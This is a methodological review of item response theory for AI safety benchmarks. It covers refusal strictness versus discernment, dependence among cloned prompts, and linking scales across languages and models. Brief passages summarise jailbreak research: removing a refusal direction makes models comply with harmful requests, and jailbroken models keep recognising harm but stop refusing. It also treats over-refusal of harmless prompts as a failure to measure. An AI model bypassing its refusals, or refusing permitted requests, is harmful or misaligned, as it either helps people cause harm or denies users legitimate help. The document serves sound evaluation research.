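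Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that a curve that only rises is the wrong shape for tendencies of this kind, which they call propensities. They give each item two limits, b_l and b_u, and a model tends to succeed if its propensity lies between them:

P(success) = A · σ(a′(θ − b_l)) · σ(a′(b_u − θ)).

The first σ falls towards zero when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second when it has too much. Psychometricians have long used similar curves, called unfolding models, for attitudes. Two adjustments keep the limits easy to interpret. The first, a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the band, makes the edges steeper when the band is narrow. The second, A = 1/σ(a′r)², makes success certain in the middle. The probability at each limit is then close to 50%, the value at b in the 2PL. If b_u goes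 to infinity, so that no amount of the propensity is too much, the formula becomes the 2PL with b = b_l.

For example, a landlord asks, "My tenant has changed the lock on my garden shed. How can I get in?" A strict scoring rule might require the model to explain the landlord's legal options without describing how to force the lock, so both a refusal and a full answer would fail. If the limits are −1 and 3 and a = 1, a model at θ = 1 always succeeds, models at −1 and 3 succeed 54% of the time, and models at −2 and 4 succeed 17% of the time. A 2PL fitted to such an item would count the strictest models' failures as a lack of strictness.

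Most safety prompts are simpler than this. For a plainly harmful request, more refusal always helps and only the lower limit matters. For a plainly harmless one, more refusal always hurts and only the upper limit matters. A rising curve is therefore reasonable for a test made up entirely of harmful requests, and a falling one for harmless requests. The two-sided curve reappears when an evaluator scores a harmful prompt and its harmless twin together. If the two responses are independent once strictness is known, the chance of passing both is

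σ(θ − b_l) · σ(b_u − θ),

which is the two-sided formula without the adjustments. With limits of −2 and 2, a model at 0 passes both prompts 78% of the time and a very strict model at 3 only 27%. If both limits are at 0, no degree of strictness gives a better chance than 25%, and a model that reliably passes such a pair must be using discernment. Setting the peak to 100%, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues do, would erase that information, so the unadjusted product suits twins better.

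No one has directly tested the two-sided model on refusal. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues studied a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a tendency to pronounce on things one doesn't know. GPT-4.1 set each item's limits from a written rubric rather than from response data. The researchers then used system prompts to push 12 language models towards one extreme or the other in seven steps. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the measured propensity correlated with the intended one at 0.90 or more. Adding propensities to a predictor based on capabilities raised its accuracy on unseen benchmarks by an average of 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results support measuring propensities, but they don't show that the curve needs two sides.

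A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), proposes a general set of propensities with rubrics and banks of synthetic items, so that results from different studies are comparable. The approach could assign limits to a new safety prompt before any model had answered it. However, it depends on a language model judging those limits accurately from the text, and language models have estimated the difficulty of examination questions poorly.

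### Refusal directions inside a model

Research on the internal workings of language models offers evidence about whether refusal is a single trait, though it may not settle the question. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations, and a direction is a particular pattern of change in those numbers. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal in safety-trained models. When they removed it, models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, models refused harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as independent confirmation that refusal is a single trait.

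Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal and found "concept cones" with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Any direction within a cone could strengthen refusal. Zhao and colleagues, also cited in *Minionese*, separated a direction for recognizing harm from one for refusing. After some jailbreaks, a model still represented the request as harmful but no longer refused it. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang and Sun similarly separated detecting harm from carrying out the refusal.

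Whether a model has a single refusal direction or a cone of them doesn't determine how many traits are needed to describe how models differ. Suppose every model has exactly one refusal direction and refuses when a prompt's score along it passes a threshold. In one model, requests about drugs might score high and requests about weapons low, while in another the pattern is reversed. An evaluator would then need two numbers to describe how the models differ, even though each has a single refusal mechanism.

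A model might have five separate mechanisms for refusal, but if developers who invest more in safety training strengthen all five together, one number per model will still predict the responses well. An item response model describes variation across a group of models, and a mechanism that is identical in all of them contributes none.

The division between recognizing harm and refusing resembles the one between discernment and strictness, which suggests where a second trait might come from. To test this, researchers would have to measure both directions in many models, then check whether they vary independently and whether the strength of each predicts success on harmful and harmless prompts as expected.

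## Dependence between responses to prompts from the same parent

Even if refusal is close to a single trait across a whole test, responses to twenty versions of one request can also depend on something specific to that request. Suppose a developer's safety training included many examples of burglars asking about locks. The trained model may refuse the garden shed prompt, its French translation and its slang version, even though it answers most harmless requests that sound just as alarming. Its general ability doesn't explain those refusals, so its responses to the clones are not locally independent.

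A language model's responses to different prompts can be dependent even though the model usually keeps no memory of one prompt when it answers the next. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that two items can both depend on a factor besides ability, so success on one carries information about the other.

Reading tests have the same problem when several questions refer to one passage. Psychometricians call such a group of items a testlet, and they describe the dependence by giving each test-taker an extra term for each group:

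P(safe) = σ(a_j(θ_m + h_mf − b_j)).

Here h_mf is how much more ability model m seems to have on prompts from family f than on the rest of the test. It averages zero across models and has a standard deviation of ω_f. This family effect is separate from the spread of difficulty within a family. Differences in difficulty make a clone harder or easier for all models alike, and each clone's own b_j absorbs them, so they don't violate local independence.

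### Yen's Q3

Wendy Yen's Q3 statistic, from 1984, is a common check on local independence. An evaluator calculates it for two prompts as follows.

1. Fit the item response model and estimate every language model's ability.
2. Calculate each language model's predicted probability of success on both prompts.
3. Subtract the prediction from the observed score, which is 1 or 0. If a model had a 73% chance of success, the residual is +0.27 when it succeeds and −0.73 when it fails.
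4. Correlate the two prompts' residuals across all the language models.

If ability accounts for everything the two prompts have in common, Q3 should be close to zero. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors, cites Yen for an expected value of about −1/(n − 1) on a test of n items. The value is slightly negative because ability is estimated from the same responses. The estimate makes a model's predicted total score roughly match its actual total, so the model's residuals add up to about zero. If n residuals have equal variances and always add up to zero, their average correlation is exactly −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.05 for a test of 20 prompts and −0.005 for a test of 200.

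Sampling error matters far more. With M independent language models, a single Q3 value has a standard error of roughly 1/√M, or 0.09 for the 134 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used to study latent traits. The actual standard error is higher because models from the same developer are not independent.

### What a cut-off of 0.2 picks out

Researchers usually treat a pair of items as dependent if its Q3 exceeds a fixed cut-off. *Development of an exercise programme for balance abilities*, a study of people with multiple sclerosis, notes that published cut-offs range from 0.1 to 0.7 and that there is little evidence for any of them. The most common cut-off is 0.2. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* cites simulations that favour setting the cut-off at 0.2 above the test's average Q3 instead of 0.2 above zero.

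Neither version works for individual pairs when there are few models and thousands of prompts. With 134 models, 0.2 is only 2.3 standard errors from zero, and about 1% of independent pairs exceed it by chance. The 5,055 items in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' analysis form 12.8 million pairs, so around 130,000 would look dependent even if none were. Very easy prompts make this worse, because if only one model fails each of two prompts and it happens to be the same model, their Q3 will be close to 1.

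Suppose a test has 250 parents with 20 clones each, and every pair of clones from the same parent has a true residual correlation of 0.3. With 134 models, the cut-off would flag about 43,000 of the 47,500 same-parent pairs. It would also flag about 128,000 unrelated pairs, so three-quarters of the flagged pairs would be false positives. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a different check, which tests whether allowing two items' errors to correlate would improve the fit. This check would also produce too many false positives if an evaluator applied it to millions of pairs.

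An evaluator who knows which prompts share a parent can detect dependence much better by averaging Q3 over all the pairs in a family. A family of 20 clones has 190 pairs, and if the responses are independent, the average has a standard error of only about 0.006, so even a weak family effect would stand out. The evaluator can separate the effect of the parent from that of the topic by comparing this average with the average for unrelated prompts on the same topic.

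A cut-off of 0.2 makes more sense with thousands of models. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) calculated Q3 for five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks with between 3,467 and 4,680 models, where the standard error is below 0.02. After they subtracted the average, between 0.2% and 2.1% of pairs exceeded 0.2, which chance can hardly explain. They suspect shared templates or overlapping topics. With only 134 models, however, about 1% of pairs would exceed 0.2 by chance even if all the items were independent.

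### Several scores from one response

An evaluator can also find a suitable threshold by simulation. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) did this for rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge applies one by one to a single response. They treated each criterion as an item and 48 responses to the same prompt as the test-takers. For each prompt, they fitted an item response model, used it to generate ten artificial tables of scores that satisfied local independence exactly, and analysed those tables in the same way. Their threshold was the size of Q3 that only 5% of the pairs of criteria in the artificial tables exceeded.

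They also changed the Q3 calculation by estimating a response's quality, for each pair of criteria, from all the other criteria, so that the two scores being compared could not influence the estimate. This removes the source of Yen's negative bias but introduces a positive one, because any error in the estimate affects both residuals in the same direction. In their artificial data, the average Q3 ranged from 0.02 to 0.11 even though every pair was independent. An evaluator who expected −1/(n − 1) would have wrongly concluded that the criteria were dependent.

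On average across four datasets, about 14% of real pairs crossed the threshold in one direction or the other, compared with the expected 5%. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, 14% to 24% had unusually high positive correlations, compared with 10% to 12% in the artificial data. Among the least similar pairs, the real and artificial rates were nearly the same, at 3% to 4%.

This is suggestive, but not direct, evidence about clones, which often have very similar wording. The test-takers were repeated responses from one language model, so the study doesn't show whether different models respond differently to a family of prompts. A measure of shared words would also miss translations.

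Safety tests can have this kind of dependence too. Suppose a judge separately marks whether a response refuses, whether it avoids usable instructions and whether it avoids naming suppliers. A flat refusal passes all three, so the three marks give much less information than marks on three separate prompts. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) selects the most informative criteria for a short rubric, but its mathematical guarantee assumes local independence, and it leaves Q3 to future work.

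### The check on MultiJail

Zhang and colleagues provide the only direct check on safety data found so far. On MultiJail, the average Q3 was 0.027 for pairs of prompts in the same harm category and 0.004 for pairs in different categories. They compare the first figure with the usual cut-off of 0.2 and conclude that high refusal rates do not explain why refusal looks like a single trait.

The 0.2 cut-off is meant for single pairs, though, and an average over thousands of pairs would reach it only if dependence were strong in almost all of them. Zhang and colleagues also report no separate figure for translations of the same parent, and responses to these could be strongly dependent even if the category average is low.

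If the analysis had included all 3,150 prompt versions, divided equally among 18 harm categories, only about 5% of the pairs within a category would share a parent. Those pairs could then account for the whole gap between 0.027 and 0.004 if their average Q3 were about 0.45.

The analysis more likely contained no same-parent pairs, because each parent seems to have entered it only once. The two averages differed by 0.21 standard deviations, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶. Those figures fit the 49,455 pairs that 315 prompts can form. With 3,150 prompts there would be almost five million pairs, and the p-value would be far smaller.

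Zhang and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could measure the dependence between responses to same-parent prompts. Ten versions of 315 prompts give 14,175 same-parent pairs. The estimate for a single pair would be imprecise, with a standard error somewhere between 0.13 and 0.25, because the 61 model configurations come from only 16 base models. The average over all the pairs would be much more precise.

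### What 200 clones are worth

Suppose a test has F parents with k clones each, and residuals within a family have a correlation of ρ. The test carries about as much information as

kF / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. With 10 parents, 20 clones each and a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so 200 prompts are worth about 30. The table gives the effective number of prompts for other tests with 10 parents.

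| Clones per parent | Prompts | ρ = 0.03 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 45 | 36 | 23 |
| 20 | 200 | 127 | 69 | 30 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 252 | 92 | 33 |

The effective number of prompts never exceeds F/ρ, however many clones a program writes. With 10 parents and a ρ of 0.3, that limit is 33. Going from 20 clones per parent to 100 would require 800 more responses per model and add the equivalent of about three independent prompts. Adding parents helps much more. At the same correlation, 200 prompts are equivalent to 91 independent prompts if they come from 40 parents, and to 200 if each comes from a different parent.

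Nobody has measured ρ for safety clones, and 0.3 would be a strong effect. For prompts with discrimination a = 1 that a model passes about half the time, ρ = 0.3 corresponds to family effects with a standard deviation of around 1.5 logits, on a scale where the standard deviation of ability is 1. A standard deviation of 0.5 for the family effects gives a correlation of about 0.05, and the 200 prompts then provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. Higher discrimination increases the correlation because it multiplies the family effect. At MultiJail's average discrimination of 2.72, a standard deviation of just under 0.6 would produce a correlation of 0.3.

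An ordinary fit ignores this dependence and greatly understates the uncertainty in the ability estimate. For a language model that passes half of 200 prompts with a = 1, it gives a standard error of 0.14 logits. With a correlation of 0.3, the true standard error is about 0.37, and the nominal 95% interval contains the true ability only about 55% of the time.

The problem is just as bad for comparisons between language models. Errors in the prompts' difficulties largely cancel when two models are given the same test, but family effects don't, because they differ from model to model. In this example, two equally safe models would appear significantly different in about 45% of comparisons.

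### Inflated discrimination

Dependence can also distort the item values. The fit estimates a prompt's discrimination from how closely success on it follows ability, but it estimates ability partly from responses to the prompt's siblings. If responses to the siblings are correlated for some reason other than ability, all of these prompts seem to measure ability better than they do.

Suppose a test has 40 prompts that all measure the general trait equally well, 20 of them unrelated and 20 cloned from one parent, and that the underlying tendencies to pass correlate at 0.2 for unrelated prompts and 0.5 for clones. A single factor fitted to these correlations has loadings of about 0.35 on the unrelated prompts and 0.69 on the clones, although the true loading on the general trait is 0.45 for both. The table converts these loadings to discriminations.

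| Prompts | True discrimination | Fitted discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 20 unrelated prompts | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 20 clones of one parent | 0.85 | 1.63 |

The clones appear to discriminate 2.6 times as sharply as the other prompts, which makes each one look almost seven times as informative. An adaptive test would therefore tend to select one clone after another from the same family. The reported standard error would shrink quickly, even though the test would be measuring little besides the model's response to one request.

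Families of equal size distort the estimates less. With ten families of 20 and the same correlations, the fit raises every discrimination by only about 9%. But generated tests often have families of unequal size, because screening removes more clones from some parents than from others. An evaluator can reduce the distortion by using the same number of clones from each parent and by limiting an adaptive test to one or two prompts per family.

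### Modelling the family effect

The most complete remedy is to put h_mf into the fit, as the testlet model does. A bifactor model is more flexible, because it gives each prompt a separate loading on its family effect:

P(safe) = σ(a_j·θ_m + c_j·h_mf + d_j).

The testlet model is the special case of the bifactor model in which c_j equals a_j. For 200 prompts from 10 parents, it adds 10 standard deviations to estimate to the ordinary 2PL, while the bifactor model adds 200 loadings. With fewer than 200 language models, the testlet model is the safer choice.

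Ten family effects and one ability seem to require an integral over eleven dimensions, which would be hopeless with an ordinary grid. But the families are independent of one another once θ is known, so the probability of a language model's whole row of scores breaks up into smaller pieces:

∫ g(θ) ∏_f [ ∫ ∏_(j in f) P_j(θ, h)^xⱼ · (1 − P_j(θ, h))^(1 − xⱼ) · g_f(h) dh ] dθ.

For each value of θ, the program integrates over one family effect at a time. With 20 grid points per dimension, this takes 4,000 evaluations of a family for each language model, while a full eleven-dimensional grid would have about 200 trillion points.

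The fit then gives realistic standard errors and discriminations, and it shows which parents cause the most dependence. It needs several clones per parent, because the evaluator can't distinguish a family effect from chance with only one. It also needs many distinct language models. With 16 models, the estimate of each ω_f would be uncertain by at least 18%, even if the evaluator could observe the family effects directly.

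Whether the family effect is a nuisance depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. It is a nuisance if the aim is to measure a general tendency to respond safely. But if a parent prompt concerns something especially dangerous, the evaluator may want to know about a model's specific weakness on that request, which the general ability estimate leaves out.

No one appears to have fitted a testlet or bifactor model with an effect for each parent to perturbed safety prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used multidimensional fits to look for a few broad traits across all the items, and they report no Q3 values. One of their tests allowed for up to 22 components among the 5,055 items, which they treat as an upper limit because the test overcounts when there are far fewer models than items. Small clusters of similar prompts could account for some of these components, but that is only a guess.

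### Simpler remedies and their costs

An evaluator can also treat a whole family as one item, scored by the number of clones a language model passes. Dependence within the family then no longer matters, because the family contributes a single score. A graded response model, which handles items with several ordered scores, estimates the ability needed to reach each score. Twenty clones give 21 possible scores and 20 boundaries to estimate, so with few language models it makes sense to merge the scores into four or five bands. This approach does not estimate the difficulty of individual clones. It also requires every language model to answer the same clones, since a score of 15 out of 20 indicates more ability when the clones are harder.

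Another option is to put only one clone of each parent in each test form. No two responses to a form then share a parent, so the ordinary formulas apply. This works well with 200 parents. With only 10, the form has 10 prompts and a standard error of 0.63 logits, so leaving out the other 190 clones would lose useful information. Pooling a model's responses across several forms brings the dependence back. The method also doesn't help with calibration, where each language model usually answers all the clones.

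Clustered standard errors require the least change. The evaluator keeps the ordinary ability estimate and adds up the weighted residuals within each family:

s_f = Σ_(j in f) a_j(x_j − P_j).

The standard error is then

√(Σ_f s_f²) / Σ_j a_j²P_j(1 − P_j).

Suppose a model has an even chance of passing each of 200 prompts with a = 1, but passes all 20 clones of each of five parents and fails all 20 clones of each of the other five. Each s_f is then +10 or −10, so the standard error is √1,000 / 50 = 0.63. Ten independent prompts would give the same standard error, which is appropriate because the results are identical within each family. The ordinary formula would give 0.14.

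The clustered standard error is imprecise when there are few parents. With 10 parents, it is uncertain by roughly a quarter, and the evaluator should widen the interval accordingly. Clustering also doesn't correct inflated discrimination estimates, so an adaptive test that uses them will still choose too many prompts from the same parent. For a fixed test with dozens of parents, clustering is probably the best option for the effort, because it needs no new model or responses.

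### Mapping dependence without family labels

All these remedies assume that the evaluator knows which prompts belong together. A latent-space item response model looks for the groups in the responses. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, use the form

log-odds of success = θ_m + β_i − ‖z_m − w_i‖,

where β_i is the easiness of item i. Each language model has a position z_m on a two-dimensional map, and each item has a position w_i on the same map. The greater the distance between them, the lower the model's chance of success. Items end up close together if the same models do unexpectedly well or badly on them.

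Luo and colleagues fitted this model to 1,348 language models' scores on 5,761 items from BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Nearby items often had the same correct answer. In a navigation task, for example, the 145 items with the answer "No" formed one group and the 105 with the answer "Yes" another. Some language models evidently favour certain answers, which makes their responses to items with the same correct answer dependent even when the items otherwise have little in common.

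The scoring method also contributed to the dependence. In a separate comparison of 18 models on four benchmarks, items with the same correct option grouped together more strongly when the evaluator scored the option's label, such as A or B, than when it scored the option's text. A safety judge could create similar dependence if it tended to misread one style of response.

To measure how much this affected the models' scores, Luo and colleagues added a term for each combination of language model and correct answer. This term has the same form as a family effect, with the correct answer in place of the parent. Two of the models differed by only 14 in the number of questions they answered correctly. Leaving the estimated answer effects out of the scores moved these two models hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking.

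No one has yet applied the method to clones, but adapting it would be simple. Luo and colleagues measure grouping by counting how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task have the same correct answer, and they rescale the result so that 0 means chance and 1 means that every neighbour matches. A safety evaluator could instead search the whole map and count neighbours with the same parent, language or style. With one or two hundred models instead of 1,348, the positions of individual prompts would be much less certain, so the evaluator should repeat the analysis on random halves of the models.

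Clones can share a language or style as well as a parent. If some models read Swahili poorly, their responses to Swahili clones will be correlated across parents. Neither a testlet model with one effect per parent nor standard errors clustered by parent would account for this. If the map showed Swahili prompts grouped together, the evaluator would need to add an effect for each combination of model and language, as Zhang and colleagues did with δ_mL.

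## Whether difficulties hold across models, languages and time

A difficulty estimated this year is worth keeping only if it still applies to next year's language models. To check that, an evaluator needs a second calibration, which will have its own zero and unit. The evaluator therefore has to convert one scale to the other before comparing values, a step psychometricians call linking.

### Joining two calibrations

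Suppose a laboratory calibrates one set of safety prompts on older language models and another set on newer ones. Five prompts are in both sets and serve as anchor items. Each calibration sets the average ability of its own models to zero.

| Anchor | Difficulty, older models | Difficulty, newer models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −1.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
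| 4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The anchor prompts look 0.4 logits easier on average in the newer calibration. If their difficulty hasn't changed, the newer models must be 0.4 logits safer on average, and adding 0.4 to every value from the newer calibration puts it on the older scale. A new prompt's difficulty changes from 0.9 to 1.3, and a model's ability changes from 1.0 to 1.4.

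If the newer models are also more or less spread out, the laboratory needs a stretch as well as a shift. The mean–sigma method gets both from the anchors:

A = SD(older) / SD(newer), B = mean(older) − A · mean(newer).

A difficulty b from the newer calibration becomes A·b + B, and a discrimination a becomes a/A. In this example A is 1.03, so nearly all of the change in difficulty comes from adding B.

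Real anchors seldom agree this well. If each difficulty has a standard error of 0.3, the estimated shift has a standard error of 0.19 with five anchors and 0.07 with 40, and this error carries over to every converted difficulty. One bad anchor can also bias the shift. If anchor 4 had leaked into the newer models' training data and become 1.5 logits easier, the average difference would be 0.7, and every converted difficulty would be 0.3 too high. The median difference would be 0.5, which is why analysts often prefer linking methods that resist outliers.

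*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a more careful version for item banks that keep growing. This version filters the anchors, then chooses the conversion that brings their whole response curves closest together, giving more weight to anchors with more responses. It repeats this for every draw from the posterior distribution, so uncertainty about the link carries over into every converted item.

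Skipping the conversion between two calibrations can be a serious mistake even when they seem to agree. When Zhang and colleagues refitted their MultiJail data with 16 test-takers instead of 61, the new and old ability estimates correlated at 0.999 but differed by 0.58 on average.

Language models can also provide the link between two sets of prompts. If the same models answer both sets, the evaluator can match the average and spread of their abilities on the two scales. Li and colleagues did this in ATLAS, their adaptive testing system for knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Fitting a 3PL to all 5,600 items of the HellaSwag benchmark together would have taken too much computation, so they calibrated 50 subsets separately and linked them through the 3,467 models that had answered every item. They point out that people could rarely take so long a test, whereas language models don't tire or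 improve with practice. Linking items this way doesn't test whether they would have the same difficulties for other models.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* applies the idea to safety prompts. Existing prompts keep their difficulties when a new model is tested. If the new model is too safe for them, a search program writes harder prompts that the model passes about half the time. The same nine reference models are always used to place new prompts on the original difficulty scale, based on their responses.

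The paper doesn't guarantee that the panel will cover future models, and the link becomes fragile as models improve. Suppose a new prompt's difficulty is five logits above the abilities of all nine reference models. With 40 attempts each, they would succeed only two or three times in 360. The prompt's estimated difficulty would then depend almost entirely on the Rasch curve keeping its exact shape that far from its centre.

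### How evaluators detect DIF

Linking assumes that the anchors have kept their difficulty. Tests for differential item functioning check this one prompt at a time. The most direct test calibrates the prompt in two groups, links the scales, and divides the difference in difficulty by its standard error:

z = (b₁ − b₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²).

A value beyond about ±2 suggests differential item functioning (DIF), although an evaluator who tests thousands of prompts needs a stricter limit. Lord's χ² compares discrimination as well as difficulty, so it can also detect non-uniform DIF, where a prompt favours one group among safer models and the other among less safe ones, even if its difficulty is the same in both groups.

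Other tests use total scores and need no calibrated scale. The Mantel–Haenszel test sorts test-takers into bands with similar totals and compares the two groups' odds of success within each band. Logistic regression predicts success from the total score, the group, and their product. A group effect means the prompt is harder for one group at every ability level, and a product effect means the gap between groups changes with ability. When the groups are languages, the same models usually answer in both languages.

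All these methods face a circular problem, because to find the prompts that have shifted, the evaluator needs a scale or a total score based on prompts that haven't. The standard remedy is purification, in which the evaluator starts with every prompt as an anchor, removes those that show DIF, links again with the rest, and repeats until the set of anchors stops changing.

### The anchors for MultiJail

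Purification, which removes prompts whose difficulty changes between languages, failed on MultiJail. Zhang and colleagues first excluded prompts that nearly every model handled safely or nearly every model failed, keeping those with safety rates between 5% and 95%. Purification then removed all the remaining prompts, because a prompt might keep the same difficulty in Italian but not in Thai, and almost none kept it in all ten languages. Without the exclusion, purification left some prompts as anchors, but their range of difficulty was too narrow. The estimated effect of a language and the average shift in its prompts' difficulty then correlated at 0.94, so the fit could hardly separate the two.

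They settled for a less strict rule. They calculated Lord's χ² between English and each other language, averaged it for each prompt, and kept the 40 prompts with the lowest averages as anchors. Their multi-group model uses a tight prior to keep the anchors' shifts close to zero, rather than fixing them at zero.

The anchors show less differential item functioning (DIF) than the alternatives, but they still show some. In a separate logistic regression check, their median χ² was 20.0, compared with 51.8 for the prompts ranked below them. A value of 20 would be highly significant if the responses were independent, but they are not. The same check flagged the average anchor for non-uniform DIF in three of the nine translated languages.

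To find out how often the rule picks bad anchors, Zhang and colleagues simulated 300 datasets per condition, each the same size as their own. They shifted the difficulty of some prompts and counted how many of the 40 chosen anchors had shifted. In the balanced condition, half of the shifted prompts became 0.46 harder and half became 0.46 easier. In the one-sided condition, all of them became 0.46 harder. In the third, the shifts were drawn from the paper's MultiJail estimates, 59% of which were positive.

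| Prompts with a shift | Bad anchors, balanced | Bad anchors, one-sided | Bad anchors, MultiJail shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 17.3% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 27.0% |

When half the prompts shifted in one direction, the rule did worse than choosing at random. The main reason is probably that the shift also moves the average. If half the prompts become 0.46 harder, the average change is 0.23, and every prompt's change is equally far from that average. A method that selects prompts close to the average then can't distinguish those that shifted from those that didn't. If 60% of the anchors were 0.46 too hard, the link and every difficulty converted with it would be off by about 0.28.

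Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the last column, though it looks reassuring, is mainly a check of self-consistency. They estimated the shifts by assuming that their 40 anchors were sound.

### Perturbations that push in one direction

The one-sided condition is the worst case in the simulation and the one that most resembles a set of perturbed safety prompts. In the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, all five styles made unsafe responses far more common. The effects of rewording seem less one-sided on capability tests. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that rewording mathematics and knowledge questions changed results in both directions, though not equally.

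Suppose slang makes 80% of harmful prompts one logit harder and has no effect on the rest. An evaluator who calibrates the slang versions separately and looks for anchors whose difficulties shift with the majority will choose them from the 80%. It will look as if most prompts kept their difficulty, models are one logit less safe when prompted in slang, and the remaining 20% of prompts became one logit easier. This account fits the responses as well as the true one, but a table of prompt difficulties based on it would mislead anyone who reused it.

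If the same language models answer both the original prompts and the slang versions, the evaluator can fit all the prompts together with one ability per model. This treats any average increase as a change in the prompts' difficulty rather than in the models' ability. If different models receive different slang versions, the unaltered originals can serve as anchors. Either method is better than searching for slang versions whose difficulty appears unchanged. Both still assume that a model has the same ability on slang as on the originals, which is false for a model that reads slang badly.

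*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tests roughly 80 models on questions about local culture in 13 languages. It explicitly assumes that a question has the same difficulty in every language, so any average gap between languages counts as a difference in the models' ability. On questions without local content, estimated ability is 0.79 lower in the local language than in English. The assumption is reasonable for measuring proficiency, but the gap could equally be treated as added difficulty.

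### What the MultiJail stability figures test

Zhang and colleagues report several figures for the stability of their estimates. Each test changes only one thing, so the figures are easy to overinterpret.

| Figure | Result | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half correlation of prompt hardness | 0.985 | The sample of responses | Prompts and models |
| Overlap of the 100 largest shifts | 0.38 | The reference language | All the responses |
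| Accuracy for an unseen model family | 0.834 | The developer | Prompts, languages and judge |

The split-half correlations were 0.985 for hardness, 0.995 for ability and 0.904 for the language-specific shifts. Correlating abilities requires the same models in both halves, and correlating hardness requires the same prompts, so the split seems to have divided the responses. If so, the 0.985 means that sampling noise had little effect on the hardness estimates. It doesn't measure how hard the prompts would be for other models.

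Other reports of stability have the same weakness. *RIDE* (2025) calibrated 2,000 mathematics items on 35 language models, then added two weaker models and fitted the data again. The rank correlation between the two sets of difficulties rounded to 1.00, but 35 of the 37 models were in both fits. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* used separate random halves, but both came from one pool of models.

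The choice of English as the reference language was arbitrary, so Zhang and colleagues refitted the data with each of the other nine languages as the reference and compared the resulting lists of the 100 largest shifts. The average overlap was 0.38 on the Jaccard index, which means that two lists typically shared about 55 entries. That is far more than chance would produce, but nearly half the "problem" prompts on a list depended on which language was the reference.

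Some change in the list of large shifts is unavoidable when the reference language changes. If a prompt's English wording is unusual, all nine translations seem to shift when English is the reference, but only the English version seems to shift when Swahili is. The difficulty of each version may therefore be more stable than the list suggests. An evaluator should compare those difficulties directly and not remove prompts just because they appear in one list.

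The test on unseen model families is the most relevant to new models. In that test, the item response model did worse than a lookup of each prompt's pass rate in each language, which scored 0.863. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to having no responses from which to estimate the new family's ability. Under the two-parameter logistic (2PL) model, the missing estimate affects the predicted order of the prompts as well as the overall pass rate, because the curves relating ability to the chance of passing can cross from one prompt to another.

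A fairer test would give the item response model perhaps 20 responses from the new family and have it predict the rest. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that fitted difficulties carry over better than plain pass rates. It is also encouraging for generated tests, because by both scores, prompts that are hard for four developers' models tend to be hard for the fifth's.

### DIF between model families

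Even when difficulties mostly carry over between developers, the exceptions can change close comparisons between models. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for differential item functioning (DIF) between five model families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on five capability benchmarks. A difference between families can reflect a second trait, so they first adjusted for up to 128 response dimensions. They then kept the half of the questions with the smallest remaining family differences, preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. The models they used to choose the questions had different owners from the models they scored on the shortened test.

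Overall rankings hardly changed, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.95. But on four of the five benchmarks, when two models from different families had scored within one percentage point of each other, their order reversed in 31% to 47% of cases. Random selections of the same length typically reversed 11% to 25% of these pairs. The fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, showed no difference from random selection. Near ties within a family also reversed more often than expected, by about 10 points, so family differences explain only part of the effect.

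These benchmarks contain no safety prompts, but the finding matters for choosing anchors. If most anchors favour one developer's style of refusal, the link will be slightly wrong for other developers' models. That error can reverse the order of two models that differ by 0.1 logits. An evaluator can guard against this by repeating the link with each developer's models left out in turn and reporting how much the shift varies.

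### Language versions of capability tests

The broadest evidence on whether item parameters carry over between languages also comes from capability tests. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used 250 mathematics problems from MGSM in 11 languages and 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven. About 100 language models answered each set, and the researchers calibrated the items separately for each language.

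Difficulty carried over moderately well between languages. Under the Rasch model, the average rank correlation between two languages was about 0.50 for the mathematics problems and 0.52 for MMLU. Correlations for individual pairs ranged from 0.19 between French and Telugu to 0.72 between German and Russian. Discrimination barely carried over, with an average correlation of about 0.10. Estimates from different models in the same language agreed strongly in a split-half check, which suggests that imprecise estimates don't explain the low correlation.

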